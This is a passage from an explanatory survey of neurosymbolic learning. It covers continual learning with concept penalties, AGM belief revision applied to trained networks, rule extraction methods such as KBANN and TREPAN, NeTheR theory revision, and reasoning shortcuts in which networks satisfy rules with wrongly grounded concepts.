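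COOL keeps a small store of old inputs with the concept values that the network gave them at the time. During later training it adds a penalty for moving away from those values:

loss = loss on new task + α × average difference between stored and current concept values

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. Storing only the old answers would protect much less. Suppose the system adds two handwritten digits, and an old example shows a 2 and a 6, with the answer 8. After further training, the network could classify the same pictures as a 3 and a 5 and still get 8. Replaying the old answer would not reveal the error, but COOL's penalty would rise. The stored values must be correct, so the method also needs some human labels for the concepts.

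Marconato and colleagues built three benchmarks for this. In MNAdd-Seq, the network adds handwritten digits, and the possible sums are introduced in batches. In MNAdd-Shortcut, as Lorello and colleagues describe it, the network first receives only pairs of even digits and then only pairs of odd ones. CLE4EVR uses pictures of objects and rules about their properties. COOL sustained high performance on tasks where other strategies failed. Adding ordinary continual learning to a neural-symbolic system reduced forgetting but could leave the system with reasoning shortcuts, which damaged its concepts and later its performance.

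Lorello and colleagues report a result from another benchmark, ConCon, that supports the same conclusion. In ConCon, one rule determines the correct class throughout, but each batch of images has a different spurious cue. The usual continual-learning methods forgot little, yet relied on the cues significantly more than networks that saw all the images together, even when the methods could store every old image. Low forgetting therefore doesn't prove that a network has kept the right concept.

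COOL would fit the zebra experiment well. Before adding the quagga rule, the user could store the equid, stripe and colour values for a few hundred ordinary photographs and penalise changes to them. This would make it hard for the network to satisfy the rule by detecting fewer stripes. The benchmarks do not test this use, because their new tasks add to the old ones without making any earlier answer wrong.

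*Lost or Hidden?* (2026) tracks features inside networks through continual learning and sorts them into concepts that are retained, seemingly deleted, recovered, still decodable or lost. Some concepts become harder for a linear readout to detect as training goes on, which matters for the revision cycle because its predicates are linear probes. If retraining changes the layers below a stripe probe, the probe may give wrong values, and the user should refit it before trusting a query. Other recent work on continual learning with rules or concepts includes *Hybrid Learners Do Not Forget* (2025), *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* (2025) and *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning* (2026).

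### The theory of belief revision

Logicians had worked out what a rational revision should look like well before anyone tried it on neural networks. The standard theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows from them, and writes K ∗ φ for the set after revision by a new sentence φ. Aravanis (2025), in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, lists the eight postulates. In words, they require that:

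- the result again includes all its own consequences (postulate 1);
- the new sentence is among the beliefs afterwards (2);
- if φ does not contradict K, the revision simply adds φ and its consequences and gives up nothing (3 and 4);
- the result is consistent, unless φ contradicts itself (5);
- two logically equivalent ways of writing φ give the same result (6);
- revising by "φ and ψ" gives the same result as revising by φ and then adding ψ, provided ψ does not contradict the first result (7 and 8).

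The postulates are based on the idea of minimal change, but they do not determine which beliefs to give up. Deciding that requires ranking possible situations by plausibility. The revised beliefs are then those that hold in all the most plausible situations in which φ is true.

The quagga shows why the ranking matters. Suppose a brown-striped animal was believed to be horse-like, striped and a zebra, and the new rule forbids that combination. Dalal's method, one of those Aravanis discusses, ranks situations by how many basic facts have to change. Dropping any one of the three is enough, so they tie, and the result is only that one of them is false. The same choice arises with gradient descent. The user wants to keep the two observations and change the classification, but neither the rule nor the principle of changing as little as possible includes that preference. A penalty like COOL's would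 include it, because it penalizes changes to the concepts more heavily than changes to the answer.

AGM requires every revision to accept the new belief. Gradient training usually does so, but only to a degree. The quagga rule reached 0.94 and the flightless penguins 99.7%, but in one knowledge-completion run the network rejected the correction almost entirely.

Consistency is harder to judge. Because "not" is computed as 1 minus a value, a network cannot fully assert both a statement and its opposite. But it can settle on a value of 0.62 for each of several rules that cannot all be true, as the baseline did. After task separation, the knowledge base still contains both "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly", and nothing marks one as an exception to the other. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (2025) handles the same example with a paraconsistent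 logic, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. In that logic, the general rule is false for penguins, but both statements can stay in the knowledge base.

Training does worst at minimal change. In the second stage of the penguin task, the new rules fitted the old ones and the network kept what it had learned, as postulate 4 requires. When the new rules conflicted with the old ones, training also damaged beliefs that the correction did not concern, such as whether normal birds fly. The loss in ordinary training has no term for unrelated beliefs, so training protects them only if the developer replays them or penalises changes to them.

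The wording of a rule also affects training. This conflicts with postulate 6, which *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (Camargo, 2026) summarises as the irrelevance of syntax. A user could state "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" as two rules or combine them into one. If both conclusions have a value of 0.9 for a definite penguin, each separate rule falls short by 0.1, but the combined rule scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and falls short by 0.19. The slopes also differ, so two users with the same opinion could end up with different networks.

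Minimal change is not always best, though, since a network that has learned something badly wrong may need a large change. Aravanis cites work by Kelly showing that strict forms of minimal change can limit what a learner is able to discover, and work by Baltag, Gierasimczuk and Smets showing that one minimal method sometimes fails to reach the truth where more radical methods succeed.

### Series of revisions

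AGM covers only a single revision. *Belief Revision* points out that this revision produces new beliefs but not the new ranking that the next revision needs. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl therefore added four postulates for repeated revision. One of them requires that if a later belief contradicts an earlier one, the result must be the same as if the earlier one had never arrived. For a network, this would mean that training it on "penguins fly" and then on "penguins do not fly" leaves it with the same beliefs as training it on the second rule alone. This comparison would be easy to run, but Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez did not include it.

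Aravanis comes closest to connecting these postulates with gradient descent. A network with inputs of 0 or 1 and a single yes-or-no output is equivalent to a logical formula, so each change to its weights replaces one formula with another. Aravanis proves that operations satisfying the Darwiche–Pearl postulates can describe the whole sequence, provided that once the network's output for an input matches that of the fully trained network, it continues to match. One example network learned to detect whether at least two of three inputs were on. Its accuracy on the eight possible combinations rose from 50% to 62.5%, 75% and finally 100%, and it never got a combination wrong after getting it right. A second network, which distinguished handwritten zeros from ones in 30 images, also met the condition.

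This result is limited because the proof constructs the sentences that describe each step from the change that has already happened. It does not show that training on a sentence chosen by a user produces the revision that AGM prescribes for that sentence. Aravanis also notes that the design of training does not guarantee the condition, which in effect rules out forgetting along the way. The penguin network breaks this condition if the value for normal birds flying drops below the cut-off at the start of the third stage and then recovers. In both of Aravanis's examples, the network learns a single task from scratch, so such reversals are less likely than in a network that someone is correcting.

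The experiments on rules are also short. The penguin and smoker tasks have three stages, and Lorello and colleagues say COOL's benchmarks cover short time spans. Another benchmark they discuss, KANDY, uses a different logical rule for each task but presents each task only once. Their own LTLZinc can generate longer sequences in which classes disappear and return, but its continual-learning tasks involve image classes rather than user corrections.

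In the most direct test of conflicting revisions, Kyriakopoulos and d'Avila Garcez tried to add a "super-penguin" that can fly, an exception to the exception, and the network mostly failed to learn it. They expect better replay methods or network designs to help. But the super-penguin was only the second correction on the same subject, in a task with eight rules, so there is little reason yet to assume that a network can learn dozens of them.

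These experiments also don't compare forgetting after training on a rule with forgetting after training on new examples, so Wagner and d'Avila Garcez's objection to ordinary retraining still lacks the evidence needed to support it.

A user can at least monitor how much earlier knowledge is lost. *SkillEvo* (2026), which revises written instructions for AI agents rather than weights, checks each new version against both the original and the version just before it. The first comparison detects losses that build up over many rounds, and the second shows which round introduced an error. The same checks would work for a network if the user tested it on a fixed list of queries and a set of labelled images after every revision. In the smokers task, a user with such a list would have seen the value for the known smokers fall from 0.999 to 0.811 before the third stage began.

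## Extracting rules from a network and correcting rules that are wrong

A fixed list of queries can only reveal changes in the rules someone thought to include. In rule extraction, a program searches a trained network for rules that describe its behaviour, and it may find some that nobody had proposed. The result can also show that the network has learned something better than the rule an expert supplied, in which case the rule needs correcting rather than the network.

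### KBANN and "M of N" rules

KBANN, the system from Shavlik's group, first turns an expert's if-then rules into a network. Each condition and each conclusion becomes a unit. Strong links join the units that a rule connects, and weak links join other units so that training can add conditions the expert left out. Ordinary training on examples then adjusts the weights. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, added the last step, which extracts the refined rules from the trained network.

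They assume that every unit is almost fully on or fully off, so a link carries either its whole weight or nothing. They also assume that training leaves the meaning of each unit roughly unchanged, which lets an extracted rule keep the expert's name for its conclusion. This was usually true of the networks they examined, but they acknowledge it may not hold in general.

The obvious way to extract rules is to list every set of links strong enough to switch a unit on. Even with limits on the search, this method produced 322 rules with 1,582 conditions on one task. Towell and Shavlik noticed that many such rules were variations on one pattern, "at least M of these N conditions", and wrote a program that looks for the pattern directly.

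Suppose a unit has a threshold of 10.9 and seven incoming links, three with weights near 6.1 and four with weights near 1.1. The program groups links of similar weight and gives every link its group's average. One strong link and all four weak ones add up to 10.5, which is not enough to switch the unit on, while two strong links add up to 12.2, which is. The weak links can never change whether the unit switches on, so the program deletes them, and the rule becomes "at least 2 of these 3 conditions". In a real network, averaging can shift the point at which a unit switches on, so the program also retrains the thresholds before it writes the rules.

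The main test was to recognise promoters, short stretches of DNA that start the expression of a gene. The initial rules came from the biological literature and required exact matches at particular positions. They classified all 106 sequences as non-promoters, and were right 50% of the time because half the sequences were promoters. The rules extracted from the trained network were about as accurate as the network on unseen sequences, and significantly more accurate than the rules from three purely symbolic learning programs.

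The new rules accept partial matches and leave out the expert's conditions about the twist of the DNA helix, which the network had learned to ignore. One of the symbolic programs also dropped these conditions, so the fault was probably in the starting rules rather than in the network.

The second task was to find the points where a cell cuts surplus pieces out of a genetic sequence. The starting rules were right 61% of the time. The extracted rules again did about as well as the network, but so did an ordinary decision-tree program that didn't use the expert's rules. Expert knowledge may matter less when there are 1,000 examples to learn from instead of 106.

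### Fidelity and the length of a rule

Fidelity is how often the extracted rules agree with the network. It differs from accuracy because rules with perfect fidelity repeat every mistake the network makes.

A small lending model shows how fidelity depends on rule length. Suppose a unit refuses a loan when the weights of an applicant's warning signs total more than 5.5. The signs are low income (4), missed payments (3), large debts (2) and a new job (1). The unit refuses the loan for seven of the 16 possible combinations.

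| Extracted rule | Conditions | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| Never refuse | 0 | 56% |
| Refuse if income is low | 1 | 81% |
| Refuse if income is low and there are missed payments or large debts | 3 | 94% |
| As above, and also refuse for missed payments, large debts and a new job together | 6 | 100% |

The last step doubles the number of conditions to correct a single combination. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how common the combination is, but the table counts all 16 equally. If 30% of real applicants had missed payments, large debts and a new job but a good income, the three-condition rule would have a fidelity of only 70%. A useless rule can also have high fidelity. If a lender refuses 5% of applicants, the rule "never refuse" has a fidelity of 95% but misses every refusal.

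In Towell and Shavlik's tests, the M-of-N rules matched the network on 99% of the training examples for promoters and 93% for the cutting points. But on the examples that the network got wrong, they matched it only 10% and 31% of the time. The networks made few mistakes on their training examples, so these two figures may rest on very few cases. A plausible reason for the gap is that some of a network's mistakes come from many weak links adding up, and extraction deletes weak links. This is welcome if the aim is to obtain good rules about DNA, but it is a serious drawback for someone who wants to repair the network, because the rules leave out some of its faults.

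### Decision trees, proofs and deep layers

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik introduced in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, does not look at the weights at all. It treats the network as a source of labels and grows a decision tree that imitates it:

1. Run the network on its training examples and record its answers.
2. Choose the branch where more detail could improve fidelity most. Its priority is the share of examples that reach it multiplied by the share of those on which the tree and the network disagree.
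3. Generate extra examples that would reach this branch, and have the network label them, until there are at least 1,000 to work with.
4. Split the branch by the M-of-N test that best separates the network's answers.
5. Repeat until each branch almost certainly contains one class, or the tree reaches its size limit.

The extra examples are TREPAN's main advantage over ordinary tree-growing programs, which have fewer examples to use at each deeper level of the tree. Craven and Shavlik compared TREPAN with one such program, C4.5, on data not used to train either.

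| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees were limited to 15 splits and used between 9 and 12 on average. On the protein task, C4.5 needed 155. Craven and Shavlik note that some networks would require very large trees for high fidelity, so a user who limits the size may give up fidelity for a shorter tree. On the promoter task, the tree disagreed with the network on one sequence in seven, which is a lot if the goal is to learn what the network does.

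TREPAN generates each feature of an extra example separately, so it can produce combinations that never occur in reality. LIME and SHAP share this weakness. The tree is also a separate model from the network, so if a user edits a bad branch, the network stays the same until someone turns the edit into new training examples or a rule in the loss function.

The extraction method that Garcez, Broda and Gabbay published in 2001 guarantees that its rules are true of the network, which TREPAN does not do for the branches of its tree. The method puts the combinations of inputs in a partial order so that it doesn't have to test them all. In the lending example, each warning sign can only push the network towards refusal. If low income and large debts together lead to a refusal, any applicant with those two signs and others will also be refused, so the program need not check. It would start with the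 smallest combinations and test 12 of the 16.

With more inputs the saving can be much larger, but the list of rules can still become too long to read, even if the rules are proven correct. Describing a unit that switches on when at least 15 of its 30 inputs are on requires about 155 million separate "if all of these" rules. One M-of-N rule can replace them all, but only because the inputs in this example are interchangeable.

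In *Layerwise Knowledge Extraction from Deep Convolutional Networks*, Odense and Garcez (2020) tested how well M-of-N rules can describe modern image networks. For each layer, they searched for rules with the best trade-off between complexity and error. In the final layer, which chooses the class, rules that used as few as 3 of 128 units often agreed with the network more than 99% of the time. In the inner layers, they often found no rule that was both reasonably short and accurate. They concluded that extraction may be impossible as a general method for explaining a network's internal logic, although it can explain parts of a network.

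Errors also accumulate when rules for one layer depend on rules for the layer below. If a final rule needs three units and the rules for each unit are right 90% of the time, all three will be right only about 73% of the time, assuming independent errors. A more practical combination is to extract rules for the final layer only and use linear probes to find out what its few important units represent. That would fit d'Avila Garcez's later proposal to extract from small parts of a network.

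Extraction has since become a smaller part of the field. *Symbols and Neurons*, a systematic review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano from July 2026, covers 273 studies published between January 2017 and June 2025. Of these, 79 are on extraction, 71 on putting knowledge into networks during training, and 123 on hybrid systems that have symbolic parts by design. Work on extraction levelled off after 2020, while work on the other two accelerated. Rule sets and decision trees, the formats used in the 1990s, are still the most common forms of symbolic explanation.

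Stan and colleagues recommend extraction when an organisation needs reasons for a model's decisions but doesn't want to retrain it. One of the usual problems they list is that extracted rules drift away from the model. Drift is almost unavoidable in a revision cycle because every round of training changes the network, so the user has to extract the rules again each time.

### Whether people understand extracted rules

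In the early studies, Craven and Shavlik measured readability by counting the splits in a tree and the symbols in each split, while Towell and Shavlik counted rules and conditions. Towell and Shavlik's M-of-N sets had fewer rules than the expert's original set and about as many conditions in total. They judged the number of conditions in a typical rule to be well within human limits.

A short rule can still be hard to read. To apply one of the extracted promoter rules, the reader adds 3.8 for every match with one DNA pattern and 3.0 for every match with another, subtracts 3.0 for every match with a third, and checks whether the total exceeds 10. Towell and Shavlik call such rules "somewhat murky", though far clearer than the network's 3,000 links. They add that biologists already used tables of weights much like these, so the intended readers might have had less trouble than most people.

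Only tests with people can settle this, and Stan and colleagues found that studies with human participants are scarce. They also found that researchers evaluate symbolic explanations so differently that results are hard to compare. They recommend reporting fidelity alongside accuracy and, where the stakes are high, running user studies or tests designed around auditors' work. The poor results for saliency maps in several of the user studies described earlier are, on their own, little reason to think people would do better with extracted rules.

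A large set of extracted rules can still explain individual decisions, because it offers a proof trace for each case, meaning the chain of rules that led to its conclusion. This is d'Avila Garcez and Lamb's reply to the common objection that thousands of rules are no easier to understand than a network. With the 322 promoter rules, for example, someone who asks why a particular sequence counts as a promoter has to read only the few rules that applied to it.

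But a trace is a local explanation, like a LIME chart, and doesn't show what else would change if the user edited one of its rules. It also explains the rule base, not the network. If the two disagree about a case, the trace explains an answer that the network didn't give, and Towell and Shavlik's figures suggest that this happens most often when the network is wrong. The user can check for such a disagreement by running the network on the same case.

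### When the expert's rule is wrong

KBANN relies on training to correct a mistaken rule, and this can fail. Towell and Shavlik showed this on an artificial problem in which the correct rule was that exactly two of six conditions must hold. They altered the rule in 15 ways, for instance by swapping one condition for an irrelevant one, and built a network from each version. Seven of the 15 networks could not learn their training examples. A network that started from random weights learned the whole problem from 47% of the data, so in those seven cases starting from a slightly wrong rule was worse than starting without one.

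The alternative is to edit the rule itself, which researchers call theory revision. In *A Recap of Early Work on Theory and Knowledge Refinement*, Mooney and Shavlik review methods from the 1990s that revised rules by symbolic, probabilistic or neural learning. The symbolic methods cannot derive new conditions from a photograph or a recording unless someone has first described it in symbols. *Propositional Theory Revision through Neural Concept Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeTheR, a method from KU Leuven that removes this restriction.

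NeTheR needs labelled examples, a starting rule and a limit on the number of changes. Each example consists of raw data, such as a photograph, and some features that a rule can mention. In the paper's illustration, the task is to pick out photographs by Alice or Bob that show a bird or a fish, except that Alice's must not show an animal that can fly. The expert has no feature for "bird" and writes

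(Alice ∨ Bob) ∧ (hollow bones ∨ gills)

This misses penguins, which lack hollow bones, and omits the exception for Alice. NeTheR could replace "Alice" with "Alice and not hollow bones", which excludes many flying animals. It could also add a neural concept to the second bracket, changing it to "hollow bones or gills or neural concept". The neural concept is a network whose output is treated as the probability that some new, unspecified condition is true. Training adjusts the network so that the whole rule fits the labels better, and the network may learn to detect something useful, such as wings.

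To make this training possible, NeTheR converts the rule into arithmetic. "And" becomes multiplication, and "or" becomes addition over cases that cannot occur together. For example, if each bracket contained one neural concept, with values of 0.38 and 0.65, and everything else in the brackets was false, the rule would have a probability of 0.38 × 0.65 = 0.247.

### How NeTheR chooses a change

At each step NeTheR can remove a condition, add an ordinary condition or add a neural concept. It can calculate the effect of the ordinary changes exactly, but the effect of a neural concept is unknown until after training, and training one for every possible position would take too long. NeTheR therefore identifies the examples whose classification could change at a given position. It calculates the F1 score, here between 0 and 1, that the rule would have if the concept got all of these examples right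 (B) or all of them wrong (W). A number α states how close to the best case a concept is likely to come:

expected F1 = αB + (1 − α)W

S = (expected F1 − F1 of the best ordinary change) / (√(α(1 − α)) × (B − W))

S is a version of the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare an investment's extra return with its risk. In the paper's example of ten photographs, the starting rule has an F1 of 0.55. A neural concept could raise this to 0.86 or lower it to 0.50, while the best ordinary change is certain to give 0.77. With α = 0.5, S is −0.51, and NeTheR makes the ordinary change. With α = 0.8, S is 0.12, and it tries the neural concept. (The paper prints −0.44 and 0.19, apparently because of a small slip, but the choices are the same.)

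NeTheR sets α by training up to three trial concepts and updates α whenever it trains another concept. It keeps a change to the rule only if F1 rises on separate validation data, and it stops when no change looks better than leaving the rule unchanged.

### What the experiments found

Bocklandt and colleagues generated 24 target rules for each of nine public datasets, and these rules determined the correct labels. In one experiment, they made the starting rule by deleting some conditions from the target rule and the corresponding features from the data. In the other, the starting rule was an imperfect decision tree learned from the data. The table shows the average change in F1 on test data.

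| Dataset | Raw data | Rule with deletions | Learned tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses | images | +0.10 | +0.12 |
| Animals | images | +0.10 | +0.08 |
| Faces | images | +0.11 | +0.07 |
| Birds | images | +0.10 | +0.07 |
| Skin lesions | images | +0.07 | +0.05 |
| Everyday objects | images | +0.15 | +0.16 |
| Music | audio features | +0.08 | −0.03 |
| Repeated patterns | time series | +0.07 | −0.05 |
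| Starlight | time series | +0.08 | −0.10 |

NeTheR had the best average rank in both experiments, but not the best result on every dataset. CMR, a system that learns rules over named concepts, gained 0.12 on the starlight data in both experiments. A full run of NeTheR took about 22 minutes, compared with 6 for training a single neural network on the raw data. When the training examples were cut to a tenth, NeTheR's average F1 fell only from 0.88 to 0.85, while the single network's fell from 0.48 to 0.26. Much of this advantage comes from the starting rules, which scored about 0.76 before any revision.

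Neural concepts contributed less than the paper's title suggests. Across both experiments, adding ordinary conditions raised F1 by 0.02 on average, removing conditions raised it by 0.03, and adding neural concepts raised it by 0.01. On images, neural concepts raised F1 by 0.04. On the other data, they appeared to raise it by 0.14 on the validation examples but lowered it by 0.07 on the test examples. Bocklandt and colleagues think this difference arose because the image concepts build on a network already trained on many other photographs, whereas the concepts for music and time series were learned from scratch.

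In the paper's example of a successful revision, a rule about birds improved from 0.78 to 0.99 after NeTheR added an ordinary condition and a neural concept. The example is weaker than it looks, because the target rule accepts any bird whose legs are not iridescent, which must be nearly every bird. A rule that accepted every bird would probably have scored about as well.

Only one test used real labels instead of generated ones. NeTheR revised a decision tree for detecting melanoma on a dataset of 1,011 skin lesion cases and raised its AUROC from 85.0 to 86.9 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). The gain is modest and the dataset is small, but this test is closer to actual use than the tests with random rules.

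*Neurosymbolic Theory Revision through Predicate Invention* (Bocklandt, Derkinderen and colleagues, 2026) is an earlier version of the NeTheR paper, so the two are not independent evidence. It claimed that NeTheR was the only method to improve results significantly in every setting. Gustav Šír, who reviewed it for the journal *Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence*, pointed out that the losses on three datasets contradict this. He also objected that the generated target rules have the kind of structure NeTheR searches for, which favours it over the other methods.

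The revised version drops the claim, states that the method handles only propositional rules (those without variables or "for all"), and adds the breakdown by type of change. Šír then recommended acceptance, but concluded that the symbolic changes contribute the most and that the neural concepts are a fragile addition, which the breakdown supports. He also suspects that repeatedly testing candidate changes on the same validation examples made the concepts look better than they were.

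### Whether to change the rule or the network

NeTheR assumes the labels are correct and changes the rule, whereas Wagner and d'Avila Garcez assume the user's rule is correct and change the network. Neither procedure can determine whether the labels or the rule is wrong. If the labels are biased, NeTheR would tend to remove a condition that enforces equal treatment, for the same reason that the pruning by De Santis and colleagues could discard a fairness rule. Bocklandt and colleagues note that a user can mark parts of a rule as fixed, which would protect such a condition, but only if the user already knows which parts to trust.

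The revised rule may also be harder to check than the original. Someone who reads "hollow bones or gills or neural concept" can see where NeTheR changed the rule, but not what the neural concept detects, which could be wings or the sky behind most of the birds. The earlier manuscript suggests examining neural concepts with saliency maps, LIME or SHAP, but includes no such test. The revised manuscript presents the loss of readability as an acceptable trade-off for greater expressive power.

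## Networks that satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts

The person who writes a rule chooses the name of a concept such as "pedestrian", but training may attach that name to something else, so named concepts are not necessarily safer than NeTheR's unnamed ones. If the rules still produce the right answers, nothing in the loss corrects the mistake. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) informally defines a reasoning shortcut as a situation in which a system predicts accurately and obeys its rules while grounding its concepts incorrectly.

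The main example is a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. If its network reports a red light whenever a pedestrian appears, the car will still stop whenever it should. But if developers reuse the network's concepts in an ambulance and add a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will drive on during emergencies even when pedestrians are in the road. This is a problem for the revision cycle because its purpose is to change rules, and a rule change can make a previously harmless mistake dangerous.

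### A small task with 59 shortcuts

The same overview uses a very small addition task, which is easy to work through by hand. A network looks at pictures of handwritten digits one at a time and assigns each a number from 0 to 9. It never learns which digit a picture shows. It learns only that the pictures of a 4 and a 5 add up to 9, and that those of a 3 and a 2 add up to 5. The intended assignment fits both sums, but so does this one:

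4 → 3, 5 → 6, 3 → 1, 2 → 4

because 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5.

The network can label the picture of a 4 as any number from 0 to 9, as long as its label for the picture of a 5 brings the sum to 9. That gives ten possibilities for this pair, and there are six for the 3 and the 2, whose labels must add up to 5. So 10 × 6 = 60 assignments fit the training data, and 59 of them are shortcuts. Adding a thousand more pictures with the same two sums would not rule out any of the 60.

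A new sum does help. Suppose the network also learns that 5 + 3 = 8. If the picture of a 3 gets the number t, the 2 must get 5 − t, the 5 must get 8 − t and the 4 must get 1 + t. Since t can only be a whole number from 0 to 5, six assignments remain. If the network then learns that 5 + 5 = 10, the picture of a 5 must get 5, which makes t equal to 3 and leaves only the intended assignment.

The formal definition generalises this. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network assigns, and β the label that the rules derive from a set of concepts. A shortcut is any α that changes some concepts and yet satisfies

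β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues proved in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) that the shortcuts can be counted exactly under simplifying assumptions, chiefly that each input has definite concepts and each set of concepts has one label. The count is the number of assignments α that pass this test, minus one for the correct assignment. It includes only deterministic shortcuts, in which the network assigns all probability to one value for each concept.

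### When shortcuts arise

Four things determine the count: the rules, the data, the loss and the architecture of the network.

A network has more shortcuts, or ways to satisfy the rules with the wrong concepts, when the rules give many combinations of concepts the same label. Suppose there are two yes-or-no concepts, C₁ and C₂. If the label is 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four combinations has its own label, so there are no shortcuts. If the label is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations share the label "yes". When M combinations share a label, the network can map each of them to any of the M and still predict the right label. This gives M^M possible mappings, here 3³ = 27, of which one is correct and 26 are shortcuts.

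Shortcuts can remain even when the training data include every combination. Suppose the label is whether two bits differ. Each label then belongs to two combinations, so 2² × 2² = 16 assignments fit the labels, and 15 of them are shortcuts. The architecture matters more in this case. If the same network reads each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to swap 0 and 1 everywhere. The loss can also exclude some assignments, for example by penalising a network that gives two different digits the same number.

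According to *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), shortcuts come from symmetries in the rules. In its example, a network has to match four outputs to four digits using addition constraints, and swapping 1 and 2 still satisfies every constraint. Pedestrians and red lights are likewise interchangeable under the rule for the car. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) notes that training and evaluation can treat two shortcuts as a single failure if they differ only by such a symmetry.

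A developer can estimate the number of shortcuts before training the network. A program called countrss does this by turning the test above into a logical formula and estimating how many solutions the formula has. Running it would be a sensible check before adding a rule to a knowledge base, although the program assumes that the network reads each object separately.

Other results concern the size of the concept error. According to an overview by Marconato and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2024) proved that the loss on the labels can be zero while the loss on the concepts is arbitrarily large, if the labels in the data leave the concepts ambiguous and the network is flexible enough. Wang and colleagues (2023) proved a limit on the concept error for a network that reads k objects separately, provided that k copies of one concept never give the same label as k copies of another. Addition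 meets this condition, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on all have different sums. The concept error is then at most proportional to the k-th root of the label error. With two digits, a label error of 1% limits the concept error only to about 10%, times a constant. The result must also depend on the training data, because the four-digit task is also addition but has 59 shortcuts. Its training pairs never show the same digit twice.

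Bortolotti and colleagues (2025) proved that if there are no deterministic shortcuts, any network that fits the labels perfectly has the right concepts. The theorem applies only if the reasoning step is less certain about a mixture of concepts with different labels than about a single definite set. Logic Tensor Networks meet this condition with some choices of operators.

### Label accuracy and concept accuracy

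These counts show only that shortcuts are possible. To test whether training finds them, Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of system in 2023: LTN; DeepProbLog, which calculates the probability of each label from the probabilities of the concepts; and the semantic loss, which penalises a network for giving probability to concepts that contradict the label.

They first used complete data. One task was to decide whether three bits contain an odd number of ones. The network received the bits themselves, so errors could not come from misreading the input. They trained until they had 30 networks of each kind that fitted the labels almost perfectly, and all of these networks had learned a shortcut. The other task was to add two handwritten digits, and the training data included all 100 pairs of digits. The share of networks that had learned a shortcut was 100% for LTN, 96.7% for DeepProbLog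 and 82.9% for the semantic loss. When they made the networks process each bit or digit separately, the share fell to zero on both tasks.

Separate handling was not enough when the data were incomplete. The training data in the MNIST-EvenOdd benchmark contain only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for this benchmark and for one based on real driving.

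| Task | System | F1 on labels | F1 on concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd sums | LTN | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Even and odd sums | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| Even and odd sums | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Driving | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

A concept score of 0.3 is far worse than guessing, which would be right about one time in ten. The networks had evidently learned to tell many of the digits apart but consistently assigned them the wrong numbers. This is possible because even and odd digits can exchange meanings without changing any sum in the benchmark's training data.

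The driving benchmark, BDD-OIA, is more realistic. The system looks at frames from a dashboard camera, identifies 21 concepts such as obstacles and traffic lights, and derives which of four actions are allowed. Shortcuts only partly explain its low concept score. A version trained directly on human concept labels scored only 60.3, so some concepts are hard to recognise or poorly labelled. The gap between the two versions is still large, at about 21 points.

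There is little evidence about how common shortcuts are outside benchmarks. Shortcuts also do no harm to someone who needs only the labels and will never change the rules, since a network with a shortcut can be as accurate as one without.

### Satisfaction levels and drifting concepts

The 2023 paper shows that the satisfaction level in LTN is exactly 1 whenever the network assigns full confidence to concepts that fit the rules and the labels, even if they are the wrong concepts. A network can therefore satisfy a rule completely while misidentifying every object the rule mentions.

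This is awkward for revision, because a rising satisfaction level is the main sign that a revision has worked. Suppose a driving network sees a pedestrian but tends to drive on, and a user adds the rule pedestrian(x) → ¬go(x). With the product formulas, its truth value for a picture is 1 − pedestrian × go. Two very different networks could result from the retraining:

| | pedestrian(x) | go(x) | Truth of the rule |
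|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| The behaviour changes | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.955 |
| The concept drifts | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.96 |

The first network has learned to stop, while the second no longer detects the pedestrian and scores slightly higher. As in the raven example, gradient descent pushes towards both outcomes, with slopes of −0.9 for go(x) and −0.8 for pedestrian(x). Only labels for the action, or some independent check on the concept, favour the first outcome.

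*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes two ways a network can satisfy rules without learning what they mean. The first is to satisfy them trivially. In an example from Marra and colleagues, a network is given pictures of three digits and only the rule that the first two add up to the third. It can assign 0 to every picture, because 0 + 0 = 0. A developer who looks at a few outputs will notice this at once. The second is to learn a different interpretation of the symbols that still satisfies the rules, as in the even and odd sums. The outputs then look normal.

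Concepts can also go wrong after a network has learned them correctly, including when a revision adds a new concept. In an example from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, a network decides whether two objects have the same colour. It first sees only grey and red objects and learns both colours as intended. It then trains on green and blue objects, and can reach high accuracy by treating them as the two colours it already knows, for instance green as grey and blue as red. Its answers stay correct on both sets of pictures, even when it replays old examples. But it fails when shown a grey object next to a green one, because it treats them as the same colour.

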